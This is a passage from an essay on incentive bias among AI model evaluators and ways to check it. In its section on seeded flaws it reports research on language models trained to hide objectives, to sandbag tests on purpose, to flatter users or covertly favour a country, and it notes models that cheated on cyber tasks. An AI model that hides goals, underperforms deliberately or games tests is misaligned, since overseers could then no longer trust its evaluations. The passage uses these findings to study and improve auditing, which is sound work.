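| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, as "retain" implies | The quoted audit duty does not say |
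| EU Code of Practice | The company that signed | The quoted duty names no payer | The quoted duty does not say |
| Great American AI Act, draft | CAISI licenses candidates; no assignment rule listed | No rule listed | No rule listed |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Commerce Department licenses candidates; no assignment rule listed | No rule listed | No rule listed |
| MONITOR Act | The government decides on release; no rule on outside evaluators listed | No rule listed | No rule listed |
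| SAFE AI Act, draft | The government, for the evaluators it places | No rule listed | No rule listed |

"No rule listed" means the summaries by Kalkar and colleagues or Transformer don't give one. A licence can keep out incompetent evaluators, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed one. The agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before 2008 also had official status.

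States have started to license or register evaluators too. California will let organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers, but it doesn't require any developer to use one. Connecticut's pilot programme will approve up to five verifiers, and a company that passes their checks can use the result to support its defence in civil lawsuits. This legal benefit gives companies a reason to volunteer for testing, but also a stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator unless somebody else assigns one.

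## Combining and checking evaluators with different interests

Rules on payment and selection can't remove every interest. Another approach is to disclose evaluators' interests and compare reports from evaluators who want different things. In court, a judge similarly relies on each side's lawyer to expose the weak points in the other's case, even though neither lawyer is neutral. Someone choosing an AI model could read a rival's report on it next to a paid contractor's, knowing that the rival gains from a harsh finding and the contractor from a mild one.

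### Why opposed parties might reveal the truth

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985; journal version 1986) studied when a decision maker can learn the truth from people who all have something to gain. In their model, the parties can withhold evidence but can't fake it. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the result: if at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is, the parties reveal everything.

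For example, suppose a model's resistance to jailbreaks is poor, fair or good, and the developer and a rival both know which. The rival proves it if it is poor, and the developer proves it if it is good. If it is fair, the developer refutes any suspicion that it is poor, and the rival refutes any suspicion that it is good. In each case, the buyer learns the truth without knowing anything about jailbreaks.

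In Milgrom and Roberts' model, the parties already have their evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked how to get people to look for evidence when the search is hard work and the employer can't see how hard they tried. In their model, the employer can tie pay only to the decision it eventually makes. Suppose a company hires one evaluator to look for reasons to delay a model's release and reasons to speed it up. If the evaluator finds strong reasons on both sides, they cancel out and the company keeps its original date, just as it would if the evaluator had found nothing. Pay that depends on the decision therefore can't reward a thorough search. But if the company hires two advocates and pays one for a delay and the other for an earlier release, each has a reason to search. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the paper concludes that two opposed advocates either produce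 more information than one unbiased agent or cost less in pay.

This need not conflict with the purpose of the rule that an evaluator's fee should never depend on its findings. The rule protects against a bonus for a mild report when nobody has a matching reward for a harsh one. A bug bounty already supplies half of Dewatripont and Tirole's arrangement by paying hunters to argue that a flaw exists, while the developer's staff have reason to argue that it doesn't.

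### What has to be true for this to work

Both arguments depend on claims that other people can verify. A saved conversation, with the model's version and settings, lets someone else repeat a jailbreak. Outsiders can't check a result from a secret benchmark or a passage the developer has redacted, and two honest people may disagree about whether a reply was "manipulative". It is also much easier to prove that a flaw exists than that none does. A developer with a good model can show thousands of failed attacks but can't rule out that the next one will succeed.

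Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, analyse claims that are only partly verifiable, where a source can misrepresent the facts but loses more the more it distorts them. Adding a source with the opposite bias helps the reader if the new source would lose enough by misreporting. Otherwise it may restrain the original source while adding distortions of its own. A rival that publishes its test questions and answers risks much more embarrassment if it exaggerates than one that calls a competitor's model "the worst" without giving a score.

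An experiment with 324 people suggests that combining advisers with opposing interests need not have a large downside. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) gave students multiple-choice mathematics problems and paid them for correct answers. Before each problem, two participants, called experts, saw the solution and told the others which answer to pick. One expert earned money when the listeners were right and the other when they were wrong, but the listeners didn't know which was which. The listeners did better than students who worked alone, although in theory they should have ignored both experts. This was mainly because both experts sometimes told the truth and listeners trusted them when they agreed.

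The researchers then added fines and checks.

| Added to the competition between experts | Effect on the experts' honesty |
|---|---|
| $15 fine for lying | 44% more likely to tell the truth |
| $1 fine for lying | Also clearly more honest |
| Certain check, no fine | No clear effect |
| Certain check, $1 fine if caught lying | 46% more likely to tell the truth |
| Experts exchange reasons | No clear effect, but listeners chose better |

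A check with no penalty had no clear effect, so publishing a second evaluator's results may not be enough if the first loses nothing by being contradicted. The last row suggests that evaluators should answer each other's arguments in public even if neither becomes more honest. But listeners had it easier in the experiment than they would in AI testing. One expert always wanted them to be right, and the experts changed with every problem, so they had no chance to retaliate. Listeners also tended to trust experts who agreed, which would fail with two contractors who both hoped for more work from the same developer.

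The parties' interests must also really conflict. Rivals may avoid criticizing each other for fear of retaliation. They also have little reason to expose a flaw they share, so someone outside the industry has to want it known. For example, AISI found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cyber tasks, so none of their developers could have won customers by pointing out that a competitor's model cheated.

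Finally, somebody has to hold the missing evidence and be able to reveal it. Gentzkow and Kamenica show what happens when nobody can, using a hypothetical market with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working for any patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work. Each company can either let patients find out whether its drug works for them or say nothing.

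| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 says nothing | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

The figures are the shares of all patients who buy from company 1 and company 2. Each company sells more by saying nothing, whatever its competitor does, so patients learn nothing. Yet both companies would sell more if both revealed their test results. If each company could also test its competitor's drug, revealing those results would raise its share from 25% to 40%, and patients could learn everything. AI developers can't test a competitor's unreleased models or see how its staff use them, so competition could leave the public knowing less about those topics.

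Adding an evaluator can make the existing ones disclose less. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, consider parties who can conceal evidence but not fake it, and who may each know something the other doesn't. If disclosure is costly, each party discloses less when the other is more informative. An evaluator deciding whether to publish a borderline finding expects the other's report to move readers towards the truth anyway, so it gains less from paying to publish. Readers can then be worse off with two opposed evaluators than with one. If concealment is costly instead, each party discloses more when the other is more informative, because an evaluator that hides a finding to mislead readers expects the other's report to correct them.

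In AI testing, disclosing a finding is often harder than concealing it, because the evaluator has to remove dangerous details, negotiate redactions and perhaps pay a lawyer. An evaluator who conceals a finding risks nothing unless somebody can discover it. Anyone who relies on several evaluators should therefore reduce the work and expense of publishing, and keep a full log of the tests so that hiding a finding is risky.

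Even under good conditions, opposed evaluators aren't always better than a neutral one. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that weighs each side's most favourable evidence with an idealised neutral investigator who averages all the evidence. The parties know more, but the investigator is unbiased, and neither system is better in every case.

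### How far to believe a rival or a contractor

A reader who knows how often each evaluator reports real flaws, and how often it raises false alarms, can correct for its bias. Suppose that 20% of models have a certain serious flaw. A rival reports the flaw with probability 0.9 if it exists and 0.3 if it doesn't. A paid contractor reports it with probability 0.4 if it exists and 0.05 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the flaw exists once a report has appeared:

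Chance of flaw = (0.2 × reporting rate) ÷ (0.2 × reporting rate + 0.8 × false alarm rate)

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 models, of which 200 have the flaw.

| What the reader sees | Models with the flaw | Models without it | Chance that the flaw exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival reports it | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Contractor reports it | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| Rival stays silent | 20 | 560 | 3% |
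| Contractor stays silent | 120 | 760 | 14% |

An evaluator's response is more convincing when it goes against the evaluator's own interests, so the contractor's accusation is stronger evidence than the rival's, and the rival's silence is more reassuring than the contractor's. The contractor's silence lowers the chance of a problem only from 20% to 14%, which is poor value if the developer paid for a month of testing to reassure its customers.

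If both evaluators report the flaw, the chance that it exists rises to 86%. It is 32% if only the rival reports it, and 2% if neither does. Like capture–recapture, these combined figures assume that, for any given model, one evaluator's report doesn't make the other's more likely. A contractor that read the rival's report before writing its own would break this assumption.

All four reporting rates are invented, and anyone using the method on a real model would first have to measure them. A wrong rate can badly mislead a reader. Suppose the rival has begun to protect its competitor and reports the flaw in only half the cases where it exists. If the rival reports nothing, the reader should put the chance of the flaw at 15%, but a reader who still assumed the old rate of 0.9 would put it at 3%.

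### Planting flaws to measure evaluators

A seeded flaw is a defect planted in a model so that researchers know what an evaluator should find. They can then measure how often the evaluator reports real problems, and how often it raises false alarms about harmless decoys, which look suspicious but break no rule.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective and not to reveal it, then asked four teams with different levels of access to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. Four teams are too few to tell how much the one failure depended on access and how much on skill.

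Later that year, AISI and its partners ran a harder version. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one group built five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did worse on certain tests than they could. The other three were decoys with odd but harmless behavior. A separate team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell them apart, and a referee enforced the rules. To win, the team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, be no more than 50% confident that any decoy was, and give readable evidence for every accusation.

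The team classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three decoys and missed one of the two sandbagging models, so only one of its four accusations was right. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Five models and one team are too few to estimate an error rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, but the exercise does show why decoys matter. Without them, the team would have caught one of two sandbagging models, and nobody would have known that it also suspected every harmless one.

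AuditBench provides a larger sample by replacing human testers with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in 56 versions of one model and trained the versions not to disclose them. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each version with each set of tools.

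With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. Success also varied with how the researchers had planted the behaviour, averaging 51.3% across tools on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

Changing the agent's tools also changed which behaviours it found. When it could read summaries from another automated tester, it identified a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and explored less. Someone who compared only these two behaviours across two evaluators' reports might mistake a difference in tools for a difference in motive.

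AuditBench can't supply the false alarm rates in the Bayesian example, because the agent succeeded if any one of its ten guesses was right and wasn't penalised for wrong guesses. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, since the training used to plant them tends to leave recognisable traces.

Measuring a single evaluator precisely takes many planted flaws. If a contractor reports 16 of 40, its estimated reporting rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 55%. If it reported the same share of 400 flaws, the interval would narrow to about 35% to 45%. The developer shouldn't choose or plant the flaws, because it could tell a contractor about them to make that contractor look good.

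All these exercises measured skill. Nobody on the teams had a client to please, and the researchers gave the AI agent no reason to favour one. A contractor that reports 40% of planted flaws may be lenient, or it may lack skill. To tell which, researchers would need to have similar evaluators look for the same planted flaws and vary what each evaluator stands to gain.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

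Opponents can also design a test together, in what is called an adversarial collaboration. They agree on the test, and on what each result would mean, before anyone sees the results. For example, a developer and a critic might agree to try each of 100 harmful requests 20 times, have a panel that neither of them chose score the answers, and call the safeguards inadequate if more than 2% of attempts succeed. This agreement would prevent the developer from later dismissing the requests as unrealistic and the critic from lowering the 2% threshold.

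Neuroscientists have tried this on a large scale with two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, while integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a network is connected. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan two years before the results were published. Supporters of both theories helped write it, along with researchers committed to neither.

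The team then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. The results paper, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), reports that some predictions of each theory held up but that the data challenged central claims of both. Workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, which the researchers mostly didn't see. Integrated information theory had predicted lasting synchronisation within the back of the brain, which they didn't see either.

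Failed predictions on both sides are good evidence that neither camp controlled the test. But the agreement didn't end the argument. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), the researchers declined to name a winner, and supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data. A developer could also reinterpret a bad result, but readers could at least compare the new interpretation with the one the developer had signed.

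Adversarial collaboration suits narrow questions best. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. They couldn't resolve that disagreement by running an experiment. By contrast, two opponents could settle in a week whether an attack gets past a safeguard more than 2% of the time, though they would still have to agree on what to ask.

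### Registering the plan and repeating the tests

An evaluator can also bind itself without an opponent by registering its plan, which means giving someone else a dated copy before testing begins. The plan would name the model version, the hours available, the kinds of attack and the rule for scoring borderline answers. If it also set the threshold for counting an attack as successful, the evaluator couldn't quietly raise that threshold to lower the reported success rate. The registered plan would also show that an assessment had begun.

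If the evaluator publishes its test plan in advance, the developer could learn which attacks to block. The evaluator could instead publish only a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short code that no longer matches if anybody edits the document, and release the plan with the results. Red-teamers also need freedom to follow up surprises, since a strict plan could keep them from pursuing the most important flaw. They can keep that freedom if their reports separate planned tests from those added later. Readers can then take success rates from the planned tests and treat the other findings as a list of things that can go wrong.

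A registered plan doesn't prove that the evaluator ran the tests honestly. For that, a second evaluator can repeat a random sample, as the engineering colleges did with a fifth of the pollution readings in Gujarat. If the original evaluator has falsified k results and the second repeats 20% of all tests, the chance that it repeats at least one falsified result is about:

1 − 0.8ᵏ

This is 20% for one false result, 67% for five and 89% for ten. A modest sample is therefore likely to expose an evaluator that routinely invents results, but not one that hides a single embarrassing failure.

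Repeating a test is less conclusive with an AI model than with a chimney, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In AuditBench, an agent investigating one planted behaviour, opposition to AI regulation, succeeded in only 8 of 16 runs, although it had the same tools and the same model each time. Two honest evaluators who each had a 50% chance of finding a flaw would disagree half the time. The second evaluator therefore needs to run each attack many times on a stored copy of the same model version and compare success rates instead of single answers.

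To catch lenient judgement as well, the second evaluator should score a sample of the original saved conversations without seeing the original scores. Neither check will reveal a flaw that the original evaluator never looked for, so the second evaluator also needs some time to search freely.

Some researchers plan to combine these safeguards. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026), part of another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, registers each theory's predictions and has replication laboratories, the original laboratories and the theories' supporters all check the analysis. Other evaluators could copy this design, but it has no results yet to show whether the combination works.

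### A randomised trial for red teaming

Researchers could measure incentive bias in red teaming directly by adapting the forensic experiment, in which experts scored the same files for opposite sides. They would recruit experienced red-teamers and randomly assign each to work for the model's developer, a competitor, or a neutral fund. Everyone would get the same model, access, instructions and fee, and would work for three days. An independent laboratory would plant ten flaws and ten decoys in the model beforehand. The testers would know that the model might contain planted flaws, but not how many or what kind.

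The forensic researchers misled their experts about who had hired them. A red-teaming trial could avoid that by having a real developer, competitor and charity each act as client. To give testers a realistic hope of repeat business, the developer and the competitor would each choose half of their testers for a second paid round. The charity would choose by lottery, and its testers would know this from the start.

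Software would save every conversation. Each tester would first record all suspected failures, with a severity rating for each, in a log that the client would never see. Testers would earn a small bonus for ratings close to those of an independent panel. They would then write a report for the client and a summary for the public. Researchers could compare the three groups at every stage.

| Stage | What researchers would measure | What leniency towards the developer would look like |
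|---|---|---|
| Search | Planted flaws that appeared in the tester's conversations | Its testers trigger fewer flaws or stop earlier |
| Recognition | Triggered flaws and decoys that the tester logged | They log fewer of both |
| Severity | Private ratings compared with the panel's | They give lower ratings even when accuracy pays |
| Client report | Logged flaws that the client learns about | They leave out more of them |
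| Public summary | Logged flaws that the public learns about | They tell the client but not the public |

Suppose the developer's testers and the fund's testers both logged half of the planted flaws, but the developer's testers included 30% in the public summary and the fund's testers included 45%. The bias would be in the reporting, and a right to inspect the logs would help. If the developer's testers had instead logged fewer flaws than the fund's, inspecting the logs would help little, and changing who hires the testers would make more sense.

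The trial would need about 63 testers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points between two groups, if testers' scores typically varied by 20 points around their group's average. Three groups would need 189 testers. At $1,000 a day each, they would cost $567,000 for three days, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest in embedded evaluation and related work. Detecting a difference of 20 points would take only about 16 testers per group. Recruiting testers may be harder than paying them, because so few people are qualified.

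A cheaper version of the experiment could start almost immediately, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models and their agent. Another team could add a sentence to the agent's instructions saying who had hired it. Testing three versions of that sentence, with 16 runs per model for each version, would take 2,688 runs. The results would show whether an AI evaluator favours its supposed client, but not how people behave. The question matters because developers increasingly use AI agents for red teaming.

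The human trial would have limits too. Testers who know that a model may contain planted flaws might search harder than usual, and clients who know that researchers are watching might be slower to punish a harsh report. Three days is also too short to reproduce a years-long relationship. Finding no bias in the trial would therefore be weak evidence that an evaluator that gets most of its work from one developer is unbiased.
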